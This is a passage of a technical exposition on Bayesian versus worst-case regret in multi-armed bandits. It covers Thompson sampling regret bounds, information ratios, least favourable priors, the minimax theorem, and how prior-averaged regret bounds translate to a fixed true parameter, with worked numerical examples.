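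Lai's results hold in the limit of large T. In *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023) proved log² T upper bounds at finite horizons for normally distributed rewards, both for a Bayesian UCB policy and for UCB1, the standard frequentist version. As in the derivation above, they bound the regret at a fixed θ and then integrate over the random gap.

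The constants in Atsidakou and colleagues' theorem are large. Suppose there are two arms with reward noise of standard deviation 1 and independent normal priors on the means, each centred at 0 with standard deviation 1. At T = 10,000, the log² T term is about 380, and the terms the theorem treats as low-order add another 470. The earlier √T bound they compare against gives about 2,400, and the rough formula gives 23. The √T bound is lower in some problems, and they advise using the lower of the two bounds.

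The tie density also explains how the width of a prior affects regret. For two arms with normal priors of standard deviation σ₀ and means m apart, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m^2}{4\sigma_0^2}\Big),$$

which is largest at σ₀ ≈ 0.7m. A much narrower prior leaves little doubt about which arm is better, and a much wider one makes it likely that the arms are far apart. More prior uncertainty can therefore mean less regret in the log² T term.

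A frequentist policy reaches the same log² T rate without using the prior. The Bayesian policy's advantage appears at finite horizons. As σ₀ shrinks to zero, its regret bound becomes a constant, while the bound for UCB1 stays logarithmic. In simulations with ten arms and 1,000 rounds, averaged over 10,000 runs, Atsidakou and colleagues found that the Bayesian policy had lower regret than UCB1. Its regret fell as the prior narrowed and as the favourite arm's prior mean moved away from the others. The √T bound did not change with that separation.

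Lai's lower bound requires arms that the learner must investigate separately. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis study arms whose mean rewards are all linear functions of one unknown number, and show that a greedy policy has Bayesian regret of order log T at most. After t rounds the learner knows the number to within about 1/√t, whichever arms it played. It chooses wrongly only if the true number is about that close to a value where two arms tie, which has probability of order 1/√t, and the mistake then loses about 1/√t in expected reward. The expected loss in round t is therefore about 1/t, which sums to about log T over T rounds. Near-ties are just as likely as with separate arms, but the learner doesn't need to explore to resolve them.

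Regret can even stay bounded as T grows if the learner knows the two means, μ* and μ* − Δ, but not which arm has which. A reward from either arm is then evidence about both. For this setting, Bubeck and Liu (2013) prove in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that a Thompson sampling policy has regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ at either parameter, for every T. The large constant makes the guarantee weak in practice. At Δ = 0.1, it improves on the trivial bound ΔT only after about 58,000 rounds.

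### A guarantee for every prior

The log² T theorems fix a prior and let T grow. Their constants can be arbitrarily bad for a prior that concentrates on near-ties, so they give no uniform guarantee. Bubeck and Liu's main theorem does. For rewards in [0, 1] and any prior whatever, with Thompson sampling run on that same prior,

$$BR(T,\mathrm{TS},Q)\;\le\;14\sqrt{KT}.$$

Under some priors, every algorithm has Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. With K = 10 and T = 10,000, the upper bound is about 4,400 and this lower bound is about 16. Together they establish the √(KT) rate but determine the constant only to within a factor of 280.

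The proof uses a property special to posterior sampling. Given everything the learner has seen, the true θ and the θ it draws have the same distribution, so the best arm and the played arm do too. Attach to each arm any index computed from past data, such as an upper confidence bound. The index of the best arm and the index of the played arm then have the same expectation. The expected loss in a round splits into two pieces:

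$$\mathbb{E}[\mu^*-\mu_{A_t}]=\mathbb{E}[\mu^*-B_{A^*,t}]+\mathbb{E}[B_{A_t,t}-\mu_{A_t}],$$

where B is the index, A* the best arm and A_t the arm played. The first piece measures how far the index underestimates the best arm, and the second how far it overestimates the arm that the learner plays. Bubeck and Liu choose an index whose exploration term uses log(T/(Kn)), the fading optimism described above. The first piece then adds up to at most 6√(KT) over all rounds and the second to 7.6√(KT). The policy never computes the index, which exists only in the proof.

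A √(KT) lower bound for some priors is consistent with log² T regret for each fixed smooth prior. The priors in the lower bound put the gap near √(K/T), so they change with T, as the worst gap does. They are the least favourable priors that connect Bayesian regret to minimax regret.

### Regret as the price of information

The bound 14√(KT) takes no account of what the learner knows at the start. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved one that does. Let A* be the best arm, which is random under the prior, and let p_a be the prior probability that it is arm a. The entropy

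$$H(A^*)=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$$

measures the uncertainty about which arm is best. It is zero if the learner is certain and log K if all arms are equally likely.

Each round has an expected loss and also an information gain I_t, the expected drop in the entropy of A* from seeing that round's reward. The information ratio compares them:

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected loss in round } t)^2}{I_t}.$$

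A small ratio means that the learner can lose a lot in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot. If Γ_t never exceeds Γ, the loss in round t is at most √(Γ I_t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these losses over T rounds is at most √(ΓT · ΣI_t). The expected information gains add up to at most the learner's initial uncertainty, H(A*), so the Bayesian regret is at most √(Γ · H(A*) · T).

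It remains to bound Γ. Thompson sampling plays arm a with probability p_a, now taken from the posterior. Its expected loss is therefore the sum over arms of p_a times the difference between the expected reward of a if a is best and the expected reward of a overall. A large loss requires some of these differences to be large. But then the reward of such an arm depends strongly on whether it is the best, so seeing the reward is informative. Pinsker's inequality makes the link exact: for rewards in a range of length 1, a difference x in expected reward requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 2x². Adding up over K arms gives Γ ≤ K/2, and therefore

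$$BR(T,\mathrm{TS},Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

The table shows this for K = 10 and T = 10,000, with one favourite and nine equally likely rivals. The last column is the most a learner could lose by playing the favourite in every round.

| Prior probability of the favourite | Entropy H | Bound | Always play the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform) | 2.30 | 339 | 9,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 165 | 1,000 |
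| 0.99 | 0.078 | 62 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 22 | 10 |

A better prior lowers the entropy bound, but only through the square root of the entropy, so for a learner who is nearly certain, the crude argument in the last column gives a smaller bound. Under the uniform prior, the entropy bound is 339 and Bubeck and Liu's is 4,400. Their bound grows more slowly with K, but the entropy bound is smaller for any K below about 10¹⁷⁰.

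The entropy bound's main weakness is that it depends on which arm is best but not on how much better it is, so it keeps the √T rate even under smooth priors. For two arms and even odds, the bound is 83 at T = 10,000 and 833 at T = 1,000,000, while the integral gives rough averages of 37 and 84. Russo and Van Roy had said that they knew of no general prior-dependent lower bounds. *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) gives lower bounds on Bayesian regret that are also based on information, including some for priors of limited entropy.

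The ratio also depends on how much one arm's reward reveals about the others. If the learner sees every arm's reward in each round, Γ is at most 1/2, and the bound for the uniform prior in the table falls from 339 to 107. If mean rewards are linear in a d-dimensional unknown parameter, Γ is at most d/2 however many arms there are.

### Infinitely many actions

With many actions, the entropy H(A*) becomes the obstacle, and it can be infinite when the actions are continuous. A doctor choosing a dose from a continuous range may have no hope of finding the exact best one, but a nearby dose does almost as well. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, observed that the learner needs only an approximate version of the truth. They used this idea to derive a bound, but their proof required finite sets.

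Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*, removed that restriction. They divide the actions into cells so that replacing the best action by another in its cell costs at most ε per round. Writing A*_ε for the cell that contains the best action, they prove

$$BR(T,\mathrm{TS},Q)\;\le\;\varepsilon T+\sqrt{\tilde\Gamma\,H(A^*_\varepsilon)\,T},$$

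where Γ̃ is an information ratio for the blurred problem. Smaller cells reduce the first term and raise the entropy in the second. For linear rewards in [−1, 1] and actions in the unit ball, they choose ε = d/(2√T). With d = 10 and T = 10,000 this is 0.05, so the blur costs at most 500 and learning the cell costs at most about 2,700. The resulting rate is d√(T log T), the same as Dong and Van Roy's.

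### Wide priors in linear problems

These bounds assume rewards in a fixed range. Under a normal prior, mean rewards are unbounded, so a wider prior can lead to larger losses. In the linear-Gaussian bandit, an action is a vector a of length at most r, its reward is θ·a plus normal noise of standard deviation σ, and θ has a normal prior with covariance matrix Σ₀. The trace Tr(Σ₀), the sum of the prior variances, measures how spread out the prior is.

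A typical earlier bound was of order d√(T(σ² + r²Tr(Σ₀))), so the width of the prior multiplied √T. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, proved that for Thompson sampling the width enters as a separate term:

$$BR(T,\mathrm{TS},Q)=\tilde O\big(\sigma d\sqrt T+d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Let d = 10, σ = r = 1 and T = 10,000, and give each coordinate of θ a prior standard deviation of 10. Without constants and logarithms, the earlier bound is about 31,600 and the new one about 1,300. Only 316 of the 1,300 comes from the width of the prior.

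The second term is a one-off loss. A bad action under a wide prior loses about r√Tr(Σ₀), and the learner needs about d rounds to observe every direction once. After that the posterior is about as wide as the noise allows, whatever the prior was. The proof separately bounds the regret from rounds in which the learner's uncertainty about its chosen action is large compared with the noise, and shows that this total does not grow with T. Zhu and colleagues also show that if the prior has the same width in every direction and T is at least d, every policy has Bayesian regret of at least a constant times d·r√Tr(Σ₀), because each reward gives information about only one direction. They list the assumption that the prior is correct as a limitation of their results.

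### Priors that do not add up to one

A learner with no prior knowledge might want a prior with equal weight on every real number. Such a prior is improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution that regret could be averaged over. Baudry, Suzuki and Honda (2023), in *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, note that uninformative priors for unbounded rewards are often improper, and that Bayesian regret is then undefined.

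Taking a limit of proper priors doesn't help either. Let the means of two arms be independent and uniform between −M and M. The expected gap between them is 2M/3, and any policy's first choice is wrong half the time, so the expected regret from the first round alone is M/3. As M grows, every policy's Bayesian regret goes to infinity.

Thompson sampling still works with such a prior. With normal rewards, one observation of each arm is enough for Bayes' rule to turn the flat weights into a proper posterior, centred on the observed averages, that the learner can sample from. Its regret at each fixed θ is finite and well defined, so Baudry and colleagues analyse these policies by fixed-parameter regret.

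## Where the best average and the best worst case coincide

The √(KT) lower bound for some priors concerns average regret, but it limits the worst case too, because an average is never larger than the largest value that goes into it. For every policy π and every prior Q on the class Θ,

$$BR(T,\pi,Q)\;\le\;\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}R(T,\pi,\theta).$$

If some prior gives every policy a Bayesian regret of at least r, then every policy has regret of at least r at some θ. In the two-state example with even odds, the Bayes-optimal regret is about 3.3, so every policy has regret of at least about 3.3 in state G or state L. The bound depends on the prior. A weight of 0.99 on G gives a bound of only 0.12, while a weight of about 0.21 gives the largest bound of any prior, about 3.9. The prior that gives the largest bound is called the least favourable prior.

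For any policy, the largest Bayesian regret over all priors equals the worst-case regret, since a prior may put all its mass on the worst θ. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove this for finitely many states and actions in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. A policy with low Bayesian regret under every prior therefore has low worst-case regret.

### The minimax theorem

Imagine a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the prior. If the learner commits first, the opponent replies with a point mass on the worst θ, and the best the learner can do is the minimax regret. If the opponent commits first, the learner replies with the Bayes-optimal policy, and the opponent's best choice is the least favourable prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses the term worst-case minimum Bayesian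 regret for the outcome of this second game. The learner can only gain from moving second. The minimax theorem states that under suitable conditions the gain is zero:

$$\inf_{\pi}\sup_{\theta}R(T,\pi,\theta)\;=\;\sup_{Q}\inf_{\pi}BR(T,\pi,Q).$$

In the two-state example, suppose the learner may use only "always A", "always B", the 100-round trial, or a random choice among them made before the first round. With weight q on G, the three policies have average regrets of 100q, 100(1 − q) and 2.4q + 11.5(1 − q). The Bayes-optimal regret at each q is the lowest of these three lines. It peaks at about 10.55, where the lines for "always A" and the trial cross (q ≈ 0.106).

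If the learner moves first, it can play "always A" with probability 0.083 and the trial otherwise. Its expected regret is then 0.083 × 100 + 0.917 × 2.4 in G and 0.917 × 11.5 in L, both about 10.5.

| Policy | Regret in G | Regret in L | Worst case | Average, weight 0.106 on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.55 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 89.4 |
| Try B 100 times | 2.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10.55 |
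| Mixture | 10.55 | 10.55 | 10.55 | 10.55 |

The weight of 0.106 on G is the point where the learner's options tie, so it changes when the options change and does not estimate how likely G is. If the learner may use any policy, the tie is between quitting B when losses exceed wins by 7 and quitting when they exceed wins by 8. The weight on G then rises to about 0.21, and the minimax regret falls to about 3.9.

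The proof for a finite game needs only some geometry. Suppose there are n possible parameters and finitely many arms, rounds and reward values, so there are finitely many deterministic policies. Each policy π corresponds to the point (R(T,π,θ₁), …, R(T,π,θₙ)). Choosing at random among policies gives weighted averages of their points, so the achievable points form a convex polytope S. Let V be the minimax regret, which is the smallest value of the largest coordinate over S, and let O be the set of points whose coordinates are all below V.

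The sets S and O are convex and have no point in common, so a hyperplane separates them. This means there are weights q₁, …, qₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that Σqᵢxᵢ is at most c everywhere in O and at least c everywhere in S. No weight can be negative, because O contains points with any coordinate arbitrarily far below zero, and a negative weight would make the sum exceed c. We can therefore rescale the weights and c so that the weights add up to 1, which makes them a prior. Since O contains points arbitrarily close to (V, …, V), c is at least V, so every policy has Bayesian regret of at least V under this prior. By the opening inequality, no prior makes the lowest achievable Bayesian regret greater than V.

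In the example, S is a triangle with corners (100, 0), (0, 100) and (2.4, 11.5). The separating line runs along the edge between "always A" and the trial, and its weights are 0.106 and 0.894.

John von Neumann's theorem for two-player games gives the same result. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, apply it to environments that change over time, where θ stands for the environment's whole path.

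### When the class is infinite

Without finiteness, the equality can fail completely. Suppose there are infinitely many arms, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and the unknown θ is a positive whole number. Each arm always pays 1 if its number is at least θ, and 0 otherwise. Under any prior, the learner can choose an arm with a number so high that θ almost certainly does not exceed it, so the Bayesian regret can be made as close to zero as we like. But for any one policy, θ can be so large that the learner will almost certainly not reach a paying arm in T rounds, so every policy has worst-case regret T.

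Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem gives general conditions that exclude such cases. One player's set of choices must be compact, which rules out escapes to infinity of this kind. Both players' sets must be convex, and the score must be convex in the learner's choice, concave in the opponent's, and suitably continuous. The convexity conditions hold automatically here because regret is linear in the learner's randomisation and Bayesian regret is linear in the prior, so only compactness and continuity need checking.

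Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) prove the equality in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* for finitely many actions, bounded rewards and countably many possible outcomes under each θ, and expect it to hold far more widely. Bandits with finitely many arms and success-or-failure rewards meet these conditions. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) prove it in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* for finitely many actions and any kind of feedback signal, including signals that do not show the learner its own reward.

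The equality also depends on what the learner is scored against. Suppose we measure the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy instead of from the oracle. If the opponent chooses the prior first, the learner can respond with the Bayes-optimal policy and have no shortfall. If the learner moves first, the largest shortfall is again the minimax regret, about 3.9 in the example. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the order of moves changes the value of this game whenever two parameters share no optimal policy.

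Restricting the opponent to a convenient family of priors can also be a problem, because the family may not be convex. The family of priors with independent arms is not convex, for example, because a mixture of two such priors usually has dependent arms. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the equality holds for products of Dirichlet distributions, the standard family of priors in reinforcement learning.

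### From the least favourable prior to a policy

Under the prior with weight 0.106 on G, "always A" is Bayes-optimal because it ties with the trial, but its worst-case regret is 100. Every mixture of the two policies is also Bayes-optimal under this prior, but only the one with weight 0.083 on "always A" is minimax. Solving the Bayesian problem under the least favourable prior therefore gives the minimax regret, but not necessarily a minimax policy. A minimax policy, however, is always Bayes-optimal under the least favourable prior, because its average regret there cannot exceed V and no policy has an average below V.

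A Bayes-optimal policy is minimax if its regret at every θ is no higher than its average under the prior. Its worst-case regret then equals its Bayesian regret, and every other policy's worst case is at least that large. Symmetry often makes this condition easy to meet. *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) studies two arms for which a reward from one arm carries the same evidence as the opposite reward from the other. Both arms are then equally informative, so the learner can always play the arm that the evidence favours. The paper shows that this policy is minimax optimal if it breaks ties with a fair coin. A learner who always broke ties in favour of arm 1 would still be Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives even odds on which arm is better, but with a single round and a gap of Δ, its worst-case regret would be Δ instead of Δ/2.

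A one-shot problem shows how the least favourable prior arises. Suppose N patients each receive one of two treatments by the toss of a fair coin, and a planner then picks one treatment for everybody else. Each success counts as a point for the treatment given, and each failure as a point for the other one. Under a rule that Lim and Park take from a 2009 paper by Stoye, the planner picks the treatment with more points and tosses a coin if they are level. If the success rates differ by d, each patient's point goes to the better treatment with probability (1 + d)/2, so the planner's regret depends only on d.

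With one patient the regret is d(1 − d)/2, which is largest at d = 1/2. With 100 patients the worst d is about 0.075. The worst d shrinks like 1/√N, much as the worst gap in a bandit shrinks with T. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior here puts all its mass on states with the same gap. The least favourable prior is not unique, because many pairs of success rates have that gap.

Least favourable priors in such problems typically sit on a few points. For choosing the best of J treatments after a single experiment, *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) finds one with exactly J points, where a different treatment is best at each point. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies a planner who can collect data in two periods. If the second period's standard error is at least 0.63 times the first's, the least favourable prior is unique and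 has two points, at equal distances on either side of zero. The converse above fixes their weights, because with any others the Bayesian's cutoff for acting would differ from the minimax rule's, and the minimax rule would no longer be a best response. These priors are very different from the smooth ones that give log² T regret.

### The order of the quantifiers

It is easy to confuse two kinds of guarantee:

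- For every prior Q there is a policy, which may depend on Q, with Bayesian regret of at most r under Q.
- There is one policy with regret of at most r at every θ.

If a policy's regret stays within a bound at every θ, its average regret stays within that bound under every prior. Going the other way, from a suitable policy for each prior to one policy that meets the bound at every θ, requires the minimax theorem, which shows only that such a policy exists. The common error is to assume that the policy built for one prior meets the bound at every θ.

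It is easy to make this error with Bubeck and Liu's bound for Thompson sampling, which limits Bayesian regret to 14√(KT) under whatever prior the learner uses. In the two-state example with T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 19,800. A learner whose prior is a point mass on G plays B in every round, because no observation can change that prior. Its Bayesian regret under its own prior is zero, so the theorem holds, but its regret in state L is 100,000. By the minimax theorem, some policy has regret of at most about 19,800 in both states, but the argument doesn't show that this policy is Thompson sampling with any particular prior. Lattimore (2024), in *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, gives the same warning about problems in which an adversary chooses the losses.

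Point masses also show why the first statement must cover every prior, including mixtures. If the opponent could use only point masses, the learner could reply to each with a policy that has zero regret, and the first statement would hold with r = 0. But no single policy has zero regret in both G and L. The Bayes-optimal regret is zero when q is 0 or 1, small when q is close to either, and reaches 3.9 in between.

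### Proving that a good policy exists

An existence proof can still settle how hard a problem is. In *Bandit Convex Optimization*, Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015) study a game in which an adversary fixes T convex functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] in advance. In each round the player picks a point and sees only the loss there. Regret is the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed point. The best published upper bound at the time was of order T^{5/6}, although running a standard bandit algorithm on a suitable grid of points gives T^{2/3}. The lower bound was √T. For T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000.

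Here the unknown θ is the whole sequence of functions, and a prior can make the rounds depend on each other in any way. Bubeck and colleagues use Sion's theorem to replace the adversary with the worst such prior. They can then assume that the player knows the prior, so they only need to find a good policy for each prior. They prove that regret of order √T log T is achievable.

Their policy is a version of Thompson sampling on a fine grid. In each round, the player computes the posterior probability that each grid point is best. At least half the time, the player chooses the point with the lowest expected loss. Otherwise the player draws a point from the posterior, skipping those that would hardly beat the point with the lowest expected loss even if they were known to be optimal. With these changes, the information gained in every round limits the loss in that round, which is not true of ordinary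 Thompson sampling.

Because the losses are convex, the bound depends on the number of grid points only through logarithms. Without convexity, a prior could set the loss to 1 everywhere except at one random point, where it is 0. The player would almost surely never find that point and would incur a total loss of T. A convex function cannot dip at one point without changing around it, so a loss observed elsewhere gives information about where the minimum is.

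The result does not provide a policy that could be run against the adversary. The explicit algorithm in the same paper, which needs no prior, only reaches the T^{2/3} rate. Lattimore recounts that, up to logarithmic factors, the same argument through priors gave a bound of order d^{2.5}√T in d dimensions, which an explicit method called online Newton step now matches.

The approach also improves constants. Lattimore and Szepesvári combine their minimax theorem with the information ratio to prove that the minimax regret with K arms and adversarial rewards is at most √(2KT). For K = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 447, about a tenth of Bubeck and Liu's 14√(KT).

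Foster and colleagues use the equality of the two values in the same way, to infer that frequentist algorithms exist from Bayesian ones. Their main results are more concrete. They reduce the long problem to a one-round game around a guess M̄ at how actions lead to rewards and observations. The learner draws an action a from a distribution p, an opponent picks the true model M, and the value is

$$\inf_{p}\,\sup_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[\text{loss of } a \text{ under } M\;-\;\gamma\,D^2\big(M(a),\bar M(a)\big)\Big].$$

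The squared Hellinger distance D² measures how clearly the outcome of action a would show that the guess was wrong, and γ sets how much loss the learner accepts for this evidence. The decision-estimation coefficient is the largest such value over all guesses. For K arms, it is of order K/γ.

The definition leads to an algorithm. In each round, the learner estimates the model from past data, solves the one-round game with the estimate as M̄, and draws an action from the resulting p. The total regret is then at most of order KT/γ plus γ times the total estimation error, and the best γ gives √(KT) times the square root of that error. A related lower bound, which holds for every algorithm, matches the true rate of √(KT) for ordinary bandits, but for linear rewards it gives √(dT) where the true rate is d√T.

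### Beliefs optimised anew each round

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, use the Bayesian argument to design policies that need no prior. In each round, the learner computes a new worst-case belief, uses it for a single update, and discards it, rather than updating one prior over all T rounds.

Let q be the learner's current probabilities for each arm being the best, and p the probabilities with which it plays each arm. A belief ν describes both how the arms pay and which arm A* is best. Xu and Zeevi score a belief by

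$$\text{expected loss}\;-\;\frac1\eta\,(\text{information gain about }A^*)\;-\;\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_{A^*},\,q),$$

where ν_{A*} is the belief's distribution for the best arm and η is a learning rate. The belief with the highest score makes the learner lose a lot while teaching it little, without straying far from q. In the version called adaptive posterior sampling, a round runs as follows:

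1. The learner sets p equal to q, starting from equal probabilities, and finds the belief with the highest score.
2. It draws an arm from p and sees the reward.
3. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and the posterior probabilities for the best arm become the new q.

To bound the regret, follow the probability that q gives to the arm that turns out best in hindsight. It starts at 1/K and cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most log K over the whole game. If the learner's expected loss in a round exceeds the score by some amount, the logarithm must rise in expectation by at least η times that amount. The regret is therefore at most (log K)/η plus the sum of the scores. The information ratio bounds each score, and the best choice of η gives

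$$R\;\le\;\sqrt{\log K\,\Big(\frac K2+2\Big)T}.$$

For K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, Xu and Zeevi's bound is about 401, and it holds for every sequence of rewards, including one that an adversary chooses. Russo and Van Roy's bound for Thompson sampling with a uniform prior over the best arm is lower, at 339, but it holds only on average over a prior that the learner knows.

This construction avoids the ties that invalidated the step from the least favourable prior to "always A". The score penalises the learner's reported probabilities through a logarithm, so for a given belief exactly one report, the posterior, is best. Xu and Zeevi prove more generally that if the objective is strongly convex in the learner's choice, the best response to the worst belief is unique and is also the minimax choice.

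With success-or-failure rewards, an approximate version needs no optimisation. If the learner played an arm with probability p and it paid 1, the arm's new probability is (1 − e^{−η})/(1 − e^{−η/p}). If it paid 0, the formula is the same with −η replaced by η. The learner then rescales the other arms' probabilities in proportion. With η = 0.1, a success moves an arm from 0.5 to 0.525 and a failure moves it to 0.475. An arm at 0.1 moves to 0.15 or 0.061, a much larger relative change.

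Xu and Zeevi compared this version with standard algorithms in simulations, and averaged the regret over 100 runs:

| Environment | Result for adaptive posterior sampling |
|---|---|
| 16 arms with fixed success rates | Lower regret than UCB1, about the same as Thompson sampling |
| 16 arms, rewards taken from lines of a Jackson Pollock painting | Lower regret than EXP3, with or without the best tuning |
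| 16 arms, rates change after rounds 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 | Regret several times lower than EXP3 |
| 4 arms, rates follow sine curves | Lowest regret; Thompson sampling adapts too slowly |

EXP3, the usual algorithm for adversarial rewards, multiplies an arm's weight by an exponential of its reward divided by the probability of playing it. In the third environment, Xu and Zeevi also tested versions of the competing algorithms that knew the change points and restarted at each one. Adaptive posterior sampling had lower regret than the restarted UCB1 and EXP3 and about the same regret as the restarted Thompson sampling. The best learning rate differed between environments, and Xu and Zeevi chose the range they tested after some initial tuning, so the advantage may be smaller without it.

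Another approach fixes one prior and checks it against every opponent. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) splits the regret of Thompson sampling on any sequence into its regret under a prior over the adversary's sequences plus an excess. If the prior is hard enough to give a lower bound of the minimax order, and the excess is of the same order on every sequence, then Thompson sampling with that prior achieves the minimax rate. This avoids the quantifier error because it checks a single policy on every sequence.

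### Computing worst-case priors

Few problems have enough symmetry to solve by hand. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) approximates minimax-regret rules for treatment choice by discretising the possible states and letting the two players of the game adapt to each other over many repetitions. For sequential problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues computed worst-case priors in three settings.

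The simplest case was a bandit with success-or-failure rewards, no fixed end, and discounting by a factor γ per round, for which Gittins's index policy is Bayes-optimal. They gave each arm an independent Beta prior, a two-parameter family on [0, 1] that includes the uniform distribution as Beta(1, 1). When they fixed one arm's prior, regret was highest if the other arm had the same prior, which makes the arms as hard to tell apart as possible. With both priors free, two arms and γ = 0.9, the worst case was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which is close to uniform but puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1. The parameters rose with the number of arms and with γ, so the worst prior put less weight near 0 and 1 when there were more arms or the learner had longer to learn. These are the worst priors only within the Beta family, and a prior outside it could give higher regret.

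They next took small sets of randomly generated reinforcement learning problems, five steps long, for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. To find the least favourable prior, they started at the centre of the set of priors and computed the best policy there. That policy's regret is linear in the prior, so they could rule out every prior on the side where the regret is lower than at the centre. Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. With two candidate problems, the minimax policy was a mixture of two best responses and had the same regret under every prior, like the mixture in the two-state example. With 16 candidates, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the optimal policy for a uniform prior.

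The last setting had infinitely many possible problems, with five states, two actions and 1,000 rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues alternated between small changes to the policy that lowered its regret and small changes to the prior that raised it. They then compared the resulting policy with the best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst prior they had found, testing all three under six priors. Their policy was the most robust, although no theorem guarantees that this method finds the true minimax policy when there are infinitely many problems.

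## What a prior average says about the actual parameter

Most of the bounds on Thompson sampling above limit its average regret under a prior, but a learner faces a single θ. Several arguments turn the average into a bound for that θ, or for most values of θ. Each needs an extra condition, such as the prior giving the true θ positive probability or the problem being symmetric across all values of θ. Without such a condition, the average can be tiny while the regret at the true θ is as large as possible.

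### Most draws from the prior

Regret is never negative, so parameters with high regret must be rare if the average is low. Suppose the Bayesian regret is 100. If parameters with regret of 2,000 or more had a prior probability above 5%, they alone would push the average above 100. Regret is therefore below 2,000 with prior probability of at least 95%. The general form is Markov's inequality. For any c > 1,

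$$Q\big(\{\theta: R(T,\pi,\theta)\ge c\cdot BR(T,\pi,Q)\}\big)\;\le\;\frac1c .$$

Russo and Van Roy conclude that a bound on the growth rate of Bayesian regret also bounds the growth rate of regret itself, except on some set of parameters. We can make that set as improbable as we like by raising the constant in the bound.

The 95% refers to draws of θ from Q. A hospital that runs a thousand trials whose parameters come from Q can expect regret of 2,000 or more in at most 50 of them. The 95% does not limit the regret of a hospital that runs one trial if its θ is one of these exceptions. In the two-state example with weight 0.99 on G, the exception for "always B" is state L.

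*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) applies the same argument to a smaller family of parameters. If the family has prior probability m, the average regret within it is at most BR/m. With m = 0.01 and a Bayesian regret of 100, that average is at most 10,000, and regret is below 200,000 for at least 95% of the family. The factor 1/m doesn't depend on T, so the growth rate carries over to any fixed family. The paper concludes that the regret of posterior sampling grows at close to the √T rate as long as the true problem is not impossible under the prior. That is too strong for a continuous prior, where every parameter has probability zero, because the argument covers only typical members of the family and the true problem may not be typical.

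Knowing more than the average regret can give a tighter bound. If the root-mean-square regret is at most 100, applying Markov's inequality to squared regret shows that regret is below 447 with probability at least 95%, rather than the 2,000 given by the average alone. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, prove a bound of this kind for Thompson sampling when the unknown function comes from a known Gaussian process, a type of prior described below. Their bound on the regret exceeded with probability at most δ grows like 1/√δ, compared with 1/δ from applying Markov's inequality to average regret and log(1/δ) for UCB policies.

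Takeno and Iwazaki also prove that Thompson sampling can't achieve log(1/δ) in general. Their example has two arms whose means have a joint normal prior, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 1/2. If both means are very high, arm 2 is better by at least 1, and the learner starts with arm 1, the high rewards lead it to expect arm 2 to be only about half as good, so it almost never tries arm 2. It can lose 1 per round for half of the T rounds this way, with probability at least a constant times T^−17. A log(1/δ) bound would put regret at that probability far below T/2. The example is very unlikely, though, since at T = 1000 it needs a mean 10.5 standard deviations above its prior average, and T^−17 is 10^−51. Takeno and Iwazaki do not take it to mean that Thompson sampling is unstable in practice.

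### Dividing by the prior probability of the truth

If the prior gives the true parameter θ₀ a positive probability, the average contains the term Q(θ₀)R(T,π,θ₀), and no other term is negative. Therefore

$$R(T,\pi,\theta_0)\;\le\;\frac{BR(T,\pi,Q)}{Q(\theta_0)}.$$

For "always B", dividing the average regret by L's prior weight gives 1.0/0.01 = 100, which is exactly its regret in L because its regret in G is zero. The bound is loose when other parameters contribute to the average. Under the same prior, the 100-round trial has an average regret of 2.5, so the bound for L is 2.5/0.01 = 250, although the trial's regret there is 11.5 and no policy's regret can exceed 100.

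For Thompson sampling with prior weight 0.99 on G, Sellke and Valiant's theorem limits average regret to 0.24. Dividing by the 0.01 weight on L gives a useful limit of 24 on regret in state L, even though the learner starts out 99% sure of the wrong state.

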